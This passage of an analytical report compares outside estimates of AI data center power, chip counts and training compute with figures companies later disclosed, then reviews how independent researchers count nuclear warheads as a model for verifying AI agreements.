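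Epoch AI deliberately gives priority to the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centers below 100 megawatts attract little news coverage, but together they could hold significant computing capacity. The cooling model also doesn't work for some building designs. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

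Sales records can make up for some of the gaps, because a chip may have a known owner even if nobody knows where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how a treaty on AI could be enforced, notes that Epoch AI had traced 78 percent of the world's AI chips to a named company. The rest belong to Chinese companies, smaller known firms and unknown owners. The paper estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

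They also report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could fit in a facility that needs not much more power than that. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 17,000 H100s could complete the run in 100 days and would need about 25 megawatts of IT power. GB200s with the same capacity would need only 14 megawatts. A satellite could probably detect such a building, but someone would have to examine the right image and recognize the building among thousands of ordinary ones. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are several times larger.

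*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi tracked more than 1,000 facilities and estimated the total at over 24 gigawatts. That figure covers data centers of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the capacity serves AI.

### Why power doesn't show whether a site is training

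A site's power capacity is the most it can draw. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Individual servers also run below their rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements of an eight-chip H100 server with published data from larger systems. Even demanding training tasks drew on average no more than 76 percent of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts. Estimates based on the rating were off by 27 to 37 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for a model fitted to the measurements.

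The same gap limits studies of whole sites. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled the power capacity of 403 large American data centers, but had to assume an average load to estimate the sites' annual electricity use. Assumed loads of 48 to 70 percent of capacity gave totals of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours.

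Metered electricity use would be much better evidence, because it limits how many operations the chips could have performed. H100 servers running at 76 percent of rated power and 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would use about 68 gigawatt-hours for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Networking and cooling would bring the total to roughly 100 gigawatt-hours. An outsider with a meter reading well below that could rule out such a run on that hardware. But the average site that Guidi and colleagues studied used about 200 gigawatt-hours a year in their central scenario, so a busy AI site of ordinary size would have used enough electricity for the run even if it trained no model.

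Heat has the same limitation, because bitcoin-mining chips give off heat just as AI chips do. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image from the British company SatVu, most likely taken in 2023, that shows heat escaping from a large American bitcoin mine.

Rapid changes in power use are more revealing. In a large training run, thousands of chips start, pause and save their results together. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, this made the data center's power consumption jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. During inference, chips draw more power while they read a user's request and less while they generate the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes both patterns as easy to fake. An operator could smooth out the jumps by adding servers gradually, which would slow the work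 slightly, or make training look more like inference by running it less efficiently, which would cost perhaps 20 percent more. Outsiders would also need detailed readings from the site's own power supply, which operators don't publish.

Outsiders sometimes don't know who is using a site. Epoch AI identifies Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site only speculatively. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists a Chinese site with 221 megawatts of IT power and describes its chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". A site's user can also change. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but by May 2026 it had leased the site to Anthropic, as Trivium China (2026) reported. The substations, turbines and cooling towers would have looked the same from above before and after the deal.

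## How close have AI estimates come to figures disclosed later?

Companies occasionally publish a figure that outsiders had already tried to estimate. Comparing the two is fair only if the researchers published their estimate first, both numbers measure the same thing, and the researchers did not adjust their method to fit the company's figure.

Few comparisons meet all of these conditions. Epoch AI's tests of benchmark imputation don't, because the correct answers were already public when it ran them. Its database of data centers is also hard to test, because Epoch revises each entry as new evidence arrives. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that Epoch calculates power from the number of chips when it knows that number, and from cooling equipment otherwise. Chip counts are more reliable, but using them means an entry may already contain the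 company's own figure.

Testing estimates against later disclosures requires the older, dated estimates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), an automatic log with about 400 entries, preserves some of them. On November 6, 2026, for example, Epoch cut its estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus from 184 to 170 megawatts and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Other old estimates are available only in news reports and social media posts.

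### Colossus 2

xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and began turning it into its second large data center, Colossus 2. That September, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis article, reported 119 air-cooled chillers on the site as of August 22. They estimated that these could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Seven gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, at 35 megawatts each, pointed to a similar scale.

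In June 2026, an amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) for the stock market listing of SpaceX, xAI's new owner, put the first cluster at Colossus 2 at about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Eight months earlier, Ontiveros and colleagues had estimated the number of chips correctly and the power at 200 megawatts, 5 percent too low. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, had posted about the site's hardware before their article appeared, which may have helped them with the chip count. But the count can also be derived from their power estimate, which was based on the site's cooling. A GB200's share of its server needs about 1,830 watts, so 200 megawatts would support 109,000 of them.

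On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster, and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch AI posted that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 gigawatt until May. Epoch said xAI didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a 3DTested news article that quotes both posts, reports that Epoch estimated the cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts.

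SpaceX's prospectus shows that Musk's figure was too high, but it doesn't fully settle how accurate Epoch's was. The company reported that a second cluster, with 110,000 GB300 chips and 220 megawatts, took 64 days to bring online, but it didn't say when that happened. The accuracy of Epoch's figure for January therefore depends on whether the second cluster was already running by then.

It also depends on what SpaceX means by "compute power". A total of 210 megawatts for 110,000 chips is about 1,900 watts per chip, close to the rating of the servers alone. Epoch also reads the term as covering only the servers. The table applies Epoch's usual allowances of 14 percent for other computing equipment and another 40 percent for the rest of the facility.

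| Power at Colossus 2 in January 2026 | Only the first cluster running | Both clusters running |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, as SpaceX reported | 210 MW | 430 MW |
| IT power | 239 MW | 490 MW |
| Total facility power | 335 MW | 686 MW |

Cooling capacity is normally slightly above IT power, so the second row is the right comparison for Epoch's 350 megawatts. That estimate was about 1.5 times too high if one cluster was running and 1.4 times too low if both were. Epoch later concluded that only the first cluster was running in mid-January. If so, much of its error came from cooling equipment that xAI had installed before the chips that needed it. Musk's gigawatt is 1.5 times the highest figure in the table and almost 5 times the lowest.

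SpaceX's *DRS* (2026), a confidential draft of the prospectus, is also hard to reconcile with Musk's post. In the draft, dated March 30, ten weeks after Musk's announcement, SpaceX put the combined compute power of its two Memphis sites at 0.7 gigawatts. Colossus 1 accounts for about 0.3 gigawatts of that, which leaves about 0.4 for Colossus 2. In the same paragraph, SpaceX still called xAI the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

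Epoch AI's forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 gigawatt in May agrees well with what SpaceX later reported. By June 1, SpaceX's combined figure had risen to about 1.0 gigawatt, leaving about 0.7 for the servers at Colossus 2. With the same allowances as in the table, that is 1.1 gigawatts for the whole facility, which is the measure Epoch used. Epoch's earlier forecast, from November 2025, was too optimistic, as it had expected the facility to pass 1 gigawatt in February.

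Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), updated in August, gives the IT power as 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 in June. The first two figures are SpaceX's totals of 210 and 430 megawatts multiplied by 1.14, so their agreement with the prospectus doesn't show whether estimates from satellite images are accurate. The June figure relies more on judgment, since SpaceX had said only that it expected the next expansion. Epoch found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generating capacity for about 900, so its evidence supports a figure slightly lower than 946.

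Epoch AI lists 139 megawatts for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, and SpaceX reported about 130 in its prospectus. Epoch has updated its page since the prospectus came out, so its figure may not predate the disclosure.

### What Colossus 2 cost

The March draft also contained a cost figure that SpaceX removed before publication. It put data center construction for the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, compared with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. In the public version, SpaceX says only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

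Epoch's cost model, published in November 2025, assumes $44 million per megawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 million of this. The other $14 million pays for cooling and electrical equipment, the building, labor and land, and is the part to compare with SpaceX's figure. That $14 million is 14 percent above the industry benchmark but five times what SpaceX reported.

Colossus 2 was probably cheaper than a typical site, because xAI started with an existing warehouse. The two figures may also cover different costs. For example, xAI relied on rented gas turbines, and SpaceX didn't say whether its $2.7 million included any power generation. Even if Epoch's model overstated these costs fivefold, its total would be only about 1.3 times too high, because the chips cost so much more than the building.

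Misreading a correct figure can lead to a larger error than Epoch's estimate did. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* treats the $2.7 million per megawatt as the entire investment and concludes that SpaceX could recover its spending in less than a month from the $1.25 billion that Anthropic pays it each month for computing. At that rate per megawatt, the two clusters would have cost about $1.2 billion. Epoch's estimate with the chips included is $18.6 billion, or about 15 months of Anthropic's payments. SpaceX's AI division reported capital spending of $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Not all of that went to Colossus 2, but it makes $1.2 billion implausible as the full cost.

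### Late and misidentified buildings

Epoch did worse at Stargate Abilene, Oracle's site for OpenAI. Its timeline had the site reaching 600 megawatts on April 1, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a post by Oracle three weeks later implied that only 200 megawatts were working, which Epoch converts to about 300 megawatts of total facility power. Epoch's estimate was therefore two or three times the figure implied by Oracle's post, depending on whether the 600 should be compared with the 300 or the 200.

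Epoch moved its estimated date for 600 megawatts to late May and its date for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. It had forecast in November 2025 that Abilene would pass 1 gigawatt in July. Six buildings at Epoch's estimate of 147 megawatts each provide less than 1 gigawatt, so that milestone also moved back by about four months.

The error was in the schedule, so the power estimate for each building may still have been accurate. Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, unless it can see that cooling or power equipment is missing. It can't see how quickly workers install racks and connect the network. Some companies also call a site "operational" once it has begun to draw power, and others once the computing cluster works.

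Small delays cause large errors in power estimates because these sites grow so fast. Colossus 2 roughly doubled its IT power between January and April, and nearly doubled it again by June. A researcher who knew its final size but expected each stage two or three months too early would have overestimated its power by a factor of 2 for much of that time.

Epoch corrected its data on another site that April, for a different reason. It had counted five existing data centers and a tent as part of Meta's Prometheus, and removed them after an industry expert familiar with the project said the five buildings weren't the ones Meta had refitted. Epoch could not have found this mistake from satellite images or from anything Meta had published.

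### Chip counts

Epoch AI's first estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips was about 1.8 times too high. This is one of the fairest tests of a chip count because Epoch made the estimate before Amazon disclosed its number. Epoch now cites Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips deployed by early 2026.

The comparison for OpenAI is less clean. Josh You estimated that it had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and OpenAI has since reported 0.6 gigawatts for the end of 2024. That is enough power for about 410,000 chips if all of them were H100s. But OpenAI also had older A100s, which need only about 930 watts each, including their share of other equipment. If the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of 2023 all went to A100s, the total would be about 490,000 chips. Josh You's estimate was therefore no more than about 20 percent too high, though it is less clear that he made it without knowing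 OpenAI's power figures.

Forum estimates from late 2024 show how easily company announcements can influence supposedly independent numbers. Musk had said that xAI would have 300,000 Blackwell chips running by the summer of 2025. One forecast allowed for exaggeration and put the total at 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of 2025. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had 110,000, and Ontiveros and colleagues put another 30,000 or so at Colossus 1. The forecast was right if the second cluster at Colossus 2 was also running, which would bring the total to about 250,000. Otherwise, even the low end of the forecast was 1.4 times too high.

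The estimates for cloud companies were even less independent. Meta had said it would have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The same forecaster scaled that number by analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, and got 750,000 to 900,000 for Microsoft. Any error in Meta's figure would have carried over to the Microsoft estimate. The estimated split of Nvidia's revenue among its largest customers remains largely unchecked.

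DeepSeek's chip total is also unresolved. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis soon published a similar total with a different mix of chips. It estimated around 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and said that DeepSeek had also ordered many H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and which have about 15 percent of an H100's maximum speed. If the remaining 30,000 chips were all H20s, the fleet would be equivalent to roughly 25,000 H100s, half of Wang's figure.

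The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips is compatible with its report that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, though many people took the claim as proof that DeepSeek had lied. DeepSeek reported the chips it used for one training run, while the outside estimates covered all the chips it could use. With 50,000 H800s, it could have completed V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in under two and a half days, so one can infer very little about the run from the size of the fleet. DeepSeek's report on V3 doesn't give the total number of chips available to the company, and without that total nobody can test either outside estimate.

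### The Evolved Transformer

The largest known error came from misunderstanding what the developer had done. Google found the Evolved Transformer, a language model design, with an automated search that tried thousands of designs and kept the ones that worked best. In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts estimated that this search had emitted 284,019 kilograms of carbon dioxide. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reports that it emitted 3,223 kilograms, so the estimate was 88 times the actual figure.

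Patterson, a Google engineer, traces the error to two assumptions. The researchers had no access to Google's hardware, so they extrapolated from Nvidia's P100 chips and assumed an average American data center. Google had used its own chips in a more efficient data center, so the estimate came out about 5 times too high. The researchers also assumed that Google had trained a full-size model for every design it tried. Google had tested the designs on a much smaller task and enlarged only the best, so this assumption inflated the estimate by another factor of 18.7.

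The figures measure emissions, but the second assumption concerns computation and would have distorted a FLOP estimate just as badly. Google had an interest in the lower number, but the correction is credible because it identifies specific mistakes and because Emma Strubell, who led the 2019 study, made suggestions for an earlier Google paper on the subject.

Other writers then made the error much worse by treating the estimate for the whole search as the estimate for training the model it had found. They reported that training took two million GPU-hours, cost millions of dollars and emitted as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Patterson puts the actual training at 120 chip-hours, $40 and 2.4 kilograms of emissions, so the published emissions figure was about 120,000 times too high for training that model.

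Outsiders estimating a new model today can make a similar mistake if they misjudge how its developer carried out post-training.

### Energy per chatbot query

Estimates of how much electricity a chatbot uses rely on some of the same inputs as training estimates, and companies have answered them with figures of their own. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries put ChatGPT at about 2.9 watt-hours per query, starting from a SemiAnalysis estimate of the number of servers it ran on. In February 2025, Epoch AI arrived at about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o. It assumed 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens:

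2 × 100 × 10⁹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP

An H100 running at a tenth of its maximum 16-bit speed would take about one second to do this. Epoch assumed that the chip and its share of the server and building would draw 1,050 watts, which comes to 0.29 watt-hours over that second.

Four months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average query used about 0.34 watt-hours. Epoch's estimate was within 15 percent of that figure, although errors in several of its assumptions could have cancelled out. De Vries's estimate was 8.5 times higher than Altman's figure, but some of the gap reflects real efficiency gains because OpenAI had since changed its models and hardware. Altman didn't explain what counted as an average query or which equipment the figure covered.

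Google showed how much such choices matter when it published its own measurements that August. It put the median text request to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours when it included idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling, but at 0.10 when it counted only the active AI chips. An outside estimate could closely match one of these figures and still differ from the other by a factor of about 2.4.

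### The errors compared

The table includes one estimate of training compute itself, Vladimir Nesov's figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models.

| Case | Estimate | Disclosed figure | Error factor | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 200 MW | 210 MW | 1.05 too low | Approximate cooling capacity |
| Energy per ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.3 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 1.1 too low | Guessed model size and utilization |
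| OpenAI's chips, start of 2025 | 500,000 | 0.6 GW, or about 410,000 to 490,000 chips | Up to 1.2 too high | Unknown mix of chips |
| Colossus 2, January 2026 | 350 MW | 239 or 490 MW, converted from SpaceX's figures | Up to 1.5 either way | Cooling and chips installed at different times |
| Trainium2 chips | 1.8 times Amazon's figure | 1.4 million | 1.8 too high | Inferred mostly from data centers |
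| Stargate Abilene, April 2026 | 600 MW | 200 MW, or about 300 MW for the whole facility | 2 to 3 too high | Assumed schedule |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Under 10²⁶ FLOP for most 2026 models | At least 3 too high for the models covered | Guessed hardware and number format |
| Energy per ChatGPT query, 2023 | 2.9 Wh | 0.34 Wh in 2025 | 8.5 too high | Number of servers, and later efficiency gains |
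| Evolved Transformer search | 284,019 kg | 3,223 kg | 88 too high | Misread procedure and wrong hardware |

Only three of these cases clearly meet all the conditions for a fair test: the first cluster at Colossus 2, the Trainium2 count and the Evolved Transformer. Their errors range from 5 percent to a factor of 88. Researchers who could count equipment or work from sales and power figures were usually within a factor of 2, and within a factor of 3 even when a schedule slipped. The largest error came from guessing how a developer had carried out a computation. Estimating training compute for the newest models requires both methods.

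Nesov's estimate is the closest thing to a test of such a model, but the test is poor because McCandlish gave only an upper limit, and some of the Opus 4 models may be exceptions to that limit. If one of them was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Nesov's estimate was 15 times too high.

### Models that nobody may ever check

OpenAI may never confirm or correct the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. No rule requires it to disclose the figure for a model this old, and it might not do so even if it listed on the stock market. When SpaceX described its Grok models to investors, it mentioned future versions with "multiple trillions of parameters" but gave no figures for training compute.

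The estimates that outsiders can check therefore differ from those that most need checking. xAI built its site quickly, with the cooling equipment in plain view, and its owner later had to describe the site in a legal document. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, outsiders have mostly relied on leaks, test scores and arguments about what OpenAI was likely to do. Ontiveros and colleagues' success in counting chillers is little evidence of whether those methods work.

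Companies' motives also affect which errors become public. Google corrected an estimate that made its research look wasteful. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. A company has less reason to announce that its model took more energy or computing power than people think, unless it wants to impress investors. Most of the errors in the table are overestimates, perhaps partly because companies leave underestimates uncorrected.

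The record is also too small to test the 90% intervals that Epoch AI attaches to its estimates. Even if every disclosed figure fell inside Epoch's interval, it would take disclosures for 29 randomly chosen models to show with 95% confidence that fewer than a tenth of the intervals miss the true figure. Outsiders don't yet have an exact figure for any model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has released since 2023.

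## How do independent researchers count nuclear warheads?

Researchers outside government have estimated the size of nuclear arsenals for more than forty years, a much longer record than exists for AI. The United States has since released many of the figures it once kept secret. Outsiders almost never see a warhead, the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, but they can count the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry warheads, because these are large and governments publish a good deal about them.

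### From the Databook to the Nuclear Notebook

The modern practice began with the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, a 1984 book sponsored by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. *U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Arkin, Cochran and Hoenig, 1984), a condensed version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the American stockpile at about 26,000 weapons and broke it down by type. Almost everything about the arsenal was secret at the time. According to Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*, alarmed officials called Cochran and Arkin in to ask where they had got the numbers.

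Much of the work was multiplication. The United States had 450 Minuteman II missiles with one warhead each and 550 Minuteman IIIs with three, which makes 2,100 warheads. Its submarines had tubes for 304 Poseidon missiles, with about ten warheads each, and 288 Tridents with eight:

304 × 10 + 288 × 8 = 5,344

Arkin and colleagues give the same warhead total but count 568 missiles, not 592. The difference of 24 is the number of tubes on one Trident submarine, so they seem to have left one submarine out of the missile count but not the warhead count. A bigger uncertainty was the average of ten warheads per Poseidon missile, because each could carry from six to 14.

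A year later, in *History of the nuclear stockpile*, Norris, Cochran and Arkin used production to estimate the total. They estimated that the United States had built some 60,000 warheads since 1945 and still had about 25,500. They expected the factories to produce around 1,800 a year and the military to retire 1,100, so the stockpile would grow by roughly 700 a year. If a count based on missiles and one based on production disagree, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

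The *Bulletin* has published regular estimates in its Nuclear Notebook column since 1987. A publication list from the Nautilus Institute shows that the column's title still included the Council's name in 2002. Hans Kristensen, a coauthor since 2001, now writes the column with Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists.

### Adding up the American arsenal

The notebook distinguishes deployed warheads, which are on missiles or at bases with aircraft that can use them, from those in reserve. Together they make up the stockpile. The total inventory also includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

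*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) starts its count of submarine warheads with 14 boats that have 20 usable missile tubes each, or 280 in all. Some boats are always under repair, and official data from 2023 listed only 220 missiles as deployed. Each missile can carry eight warheads but normally carries an average of four or five, which gives 880 to 1,100 warheads, and the paper puts the total at 970. An outsider who assumed full loads would get 1,760, so even someone who knew the exact number of missiles could be wrong by nearly a factor of 2.

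The notebook's table for Russia, in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), uses the same step, multiplying 180 mobile Yars missiles by three warheads each to get 540. Doing this for all the missiles on Russia's submarines would give more warheads than the table lists. The listed totals match the number of missiles only if one submarine in each of the two classes carries no warheads, presumably because it is out of service.

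Kristensen and colleagues also estimate how many warheads the United States has assigned to each kind of weapon, including those in storage. They subtract the deployed warheads to get the reserve.

| Carried by | Deployed | In reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 950 | 1,920 |
| Strategic bombers | 300 | 505 | 805 |
| Fighter-bombers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
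| Sum | 1,770 | 1,955 | 3,725 |

The notebook gives the stockpile as about 3,700, with 1,930 in reserve. The sum in the table is 25 higher, partly because some entries are upper limits. Another 1,342 retired warheads bring the total inventory to 5,042.

Warheads in storage are the hardest to count from outside. For the United States, the government has released an official stockpile total for September 2023. Researchers can subtract the deployed warheads from a recent total and treat the rest as reserve. To count retired warheads, they add those the military gives up each year and subtract those dismantled. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s but only 69 in 2023.

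A 1999 US directive ordered that warhead dismantlement numbers stay secret, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Estimates of the US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile, 2007 and 2012*. A senior official explained that the numbers could show how fast the stockpile was shrinking, and that its size was also secret.

### Checking the count

Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty provided the best check on deployed warheads. Under the treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year. The last American figures, for March 1, 2023, listed 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many bombs were stored nearby. Subtracting the 43 bombers listed in the previous data leaves 1,376 warheads on missiles. The notebook estimates 1,370 warheads on missiles, but its researchers use the treaty data, so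 the close match doesn't independently confirm their estimate. The notebook's total for deployed weapons is higher than the treaty's because it includes 300 weapons at bomber bases and 100 in Europe.

Budgets can show that an assumption is out of date. Kristensen and colleagues expected the United States to finish retiring its most powerful bomb, the B83-1, in 2025. The 2026 budget request still included money to maintain it, so they concluded that a small number remained. Photographs can help researchers identify nuclear-capable aircraft. Only 46 of the 76 B-52 bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and small fins on the sides of the body, about 30 centimeters long, distinguish them from the conventional-only ones. Researchers have used photographs of the fins, along with other records, to list the nuclear-capable planes by tail number.

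Sometimes a single remark by an official is enough for a calculation. In early 2013 Donald Cook, who ran defense programs at the agency responsible for American warheads, said at a conference that the stockpile was a bit under 5,000, "about an 87 percent reduction" from its 1967 peak. The government had already declassified the peak, which was 31,255 warheads. Kristensen, in *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*, explains what happened next. An 87 percent reduction would leave 13 percent:

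31,255 × 0.13 ≈ 4,063

That was far below Kristensen and Robert Norris's own estimate of 4,650, so Kristensen asked Cook whether the percentage was right. Cook replied that it was a mistake and that the correct figure was approximately 85 percent:

31,255 × 0.15 ≈ 4,688

The result was only 38 warheads above their estimate, but it is less precise than it looks. If Cook rounded to the nearest whole percent, the true reduction could have been between 84.5 and 85.5 percent, which would put the stockpile between about 4,530 and 4,840 warheads. The official figure for September 2013, released later, fell inside that range.

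The exchange worked because Kristensen already had an estimate good enough to expose the error. Someone who knew only the peak and the percentage would have published a number more than 600 too low. But a check can quickly become an input to later estimates. A year later, Kristensen wrote in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that the latest notebook's estimate of 4,650 was partly based on Cook's email.

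### The limit set by plutonium and uranium

A second method doesn't require counting missiles at all. Every warhead needs fissile material, which is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Both are difficult to make, and outsiders can estimate how much a country has produced from the size of its reactors and enrichment plants and how long they ran. After subtracting what the country has used up, they divide by the amount in one weapon:

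maximum number of warheads = material available ÷ material per warhead

The method is most useful for secretive countries such as China. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this could be enough for about 1,000 warheads, but estimates that China has about 620.

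If all 1,000 warheads contained plutonium, each would have 2.9 kilograms. Outsiders don't know how much each warhead actually contains. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the plutonium would be enough for 725, and at 5 kilograms for only 580, which is fewer than China is thought to have already.

The result is an upper limit because a government need not turn all its material into weapons. It can keep some in storage, and it also needs missiles to carry the warheads and factories to make their other parts. In 1984 Arkin and colleagues found that American production depended on factory capacity and the complexity of new designs as well as on the supply of material. The chips a developer owns similarly limit the size of its training runs, but counting them reveals little about how much of that capacity the developer used.

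A ceiling also holds only if outsiders know about all the production, and it rises when production resumes. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the 1980s, though the Pentagon says only that China has made no large quantities since the early 1990s. China is now building two reactors that, by some estimates, could together yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. That would be enough for roughly 80 to 110 more warheads a year, at 3 to 4 kilograms per warhead. China says the reactors are for civilian use, and some experts consider reactors of this type a very inefficient way to make weapons material. Outsiders have less information than they once did, because China hasn't reported its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

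### The missile silos in the desert

American officials had said for several years that China planned to at least double its nuclear stockpile, but they gave the public no details. In the summer of 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found construction on a scale that supported the claim. Kristensen and Korda (2021) describe three fields of what appeared to be silos, which are underground shafts for launching large missiles.

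| Field | Work began | Announced | Found by | Silos, 2021 count | Silos, 2026 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | Late June 2021 | Middlebury Institute | 120 | 120 |
| Hami | February 2021 | Late July 2021 | Federation of American Scientists | 110 | 110 |
| Yulin, near Ordos | April or May 2021 | Mid-August 2021 | Air University | About 40 | 90 |

The first two groups are non-governmental, but Air University belongs to the US Air Force. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives a slightly different count of 119 for Yumen and dates the start of work at Hami to March.

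Work at Yumen had gone on for about 15 months before anyone outside government announced it. The other two fields became public within about five months, probably because analysts now knew what to look for. At Yumen and Hami, the silos lie about three kilometers apart in an almost perfect triangular grid. Remarks by American officials appeared to confirm that the sites were silos, not wind farms as some people had suggested. China's government has barely acknowledged them.

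Finding a silo doesn't show whether it holds a missile or how many warheads the missile carries. The Federation's researchers illustrated the problem when they announced the Hami field in *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. Their calculation, reproduced in CounterVortex's *China*, started from about 185 warheads on China's long-range missiles. Filling the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami with single-warhead missiles would raise the number to 415, and with three warheads per missile it would exceed 875. China could also leave most of the silos empty and move a few missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to target every silo.

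Five years of further images have narrowed this range only a little. In spring 2024, analysts saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath, and Kristensen and colleagues think they hid repairs to the faulty lids that American intelligence had reported. In 2025 the Pentagon said China had probably loaded more than 100 silos. The Federation of American Scientists called this a valuable update because the previous edition of the Pentagon's report had said only "at least some". But a thorough search of satellite images from several companies showed no widespread loading. Crews may have loaded the missiles when no satellite was overhead, or the Pentagon may be wrong.

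Even a loaded missile may have no warhead on it, because China is thought to store nearly all of its warheads separately. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) still assigns 150 warheads to the 320 silos, on the view that China has made about half of the warheads it will eventually need for them. The table also includes 100 warheads for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can also carry conventional explosives, on the assumption that about a third of its 300 launchers have a nuclear role. If all of them did, the figure would be 300.

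The estimate includes warheads for China's new silos largely because of a government figure. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, and Kristensen and colleagues say they can reproduce that number from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the silos. Without those warheads, their total would be about 460. The agreement between the notebook's 620 and the Pentagon's figure is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

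They themselves warn that official and unofficial reports can build on each other without readers realizing it. Kristensen also coauthors the estimates of the world's arsenals published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), so a match between its figures and the Federation's isn't independent confirmation.

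## How accurate were warhead estimates when governments released figures?

The best test of an outside estimate is the government's own count, and the United States has released more of these than any other nuclear power. The US government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) gave the size of the stockpile at the end of every fiscal year from 1962 to 2009. No administration had published the current number before. Later releases were irregular. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified*, officials don't release the figures automatically, and they declassified the 2015 figure because the Federation had asked for it.

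The table compares outside estimates with the official stockpile on September 30 of the same year.

| Year | Outside estimate | Official stockpile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 26,000 | 23,459 | 10.8% too high |
| 1985 | 25,500 | 23,368 | 9.1% too high |
| 2007 | 9,938 | 5,709 | 74% too high |
| 2008 | 5,300 | 5,273 | 0.5% too high |
| 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 | 1.7% too high |
| 2014 | 4,650 | 4,717 | 1.4% too low |
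| 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 1.3% too high |
| 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 1.1% too low |

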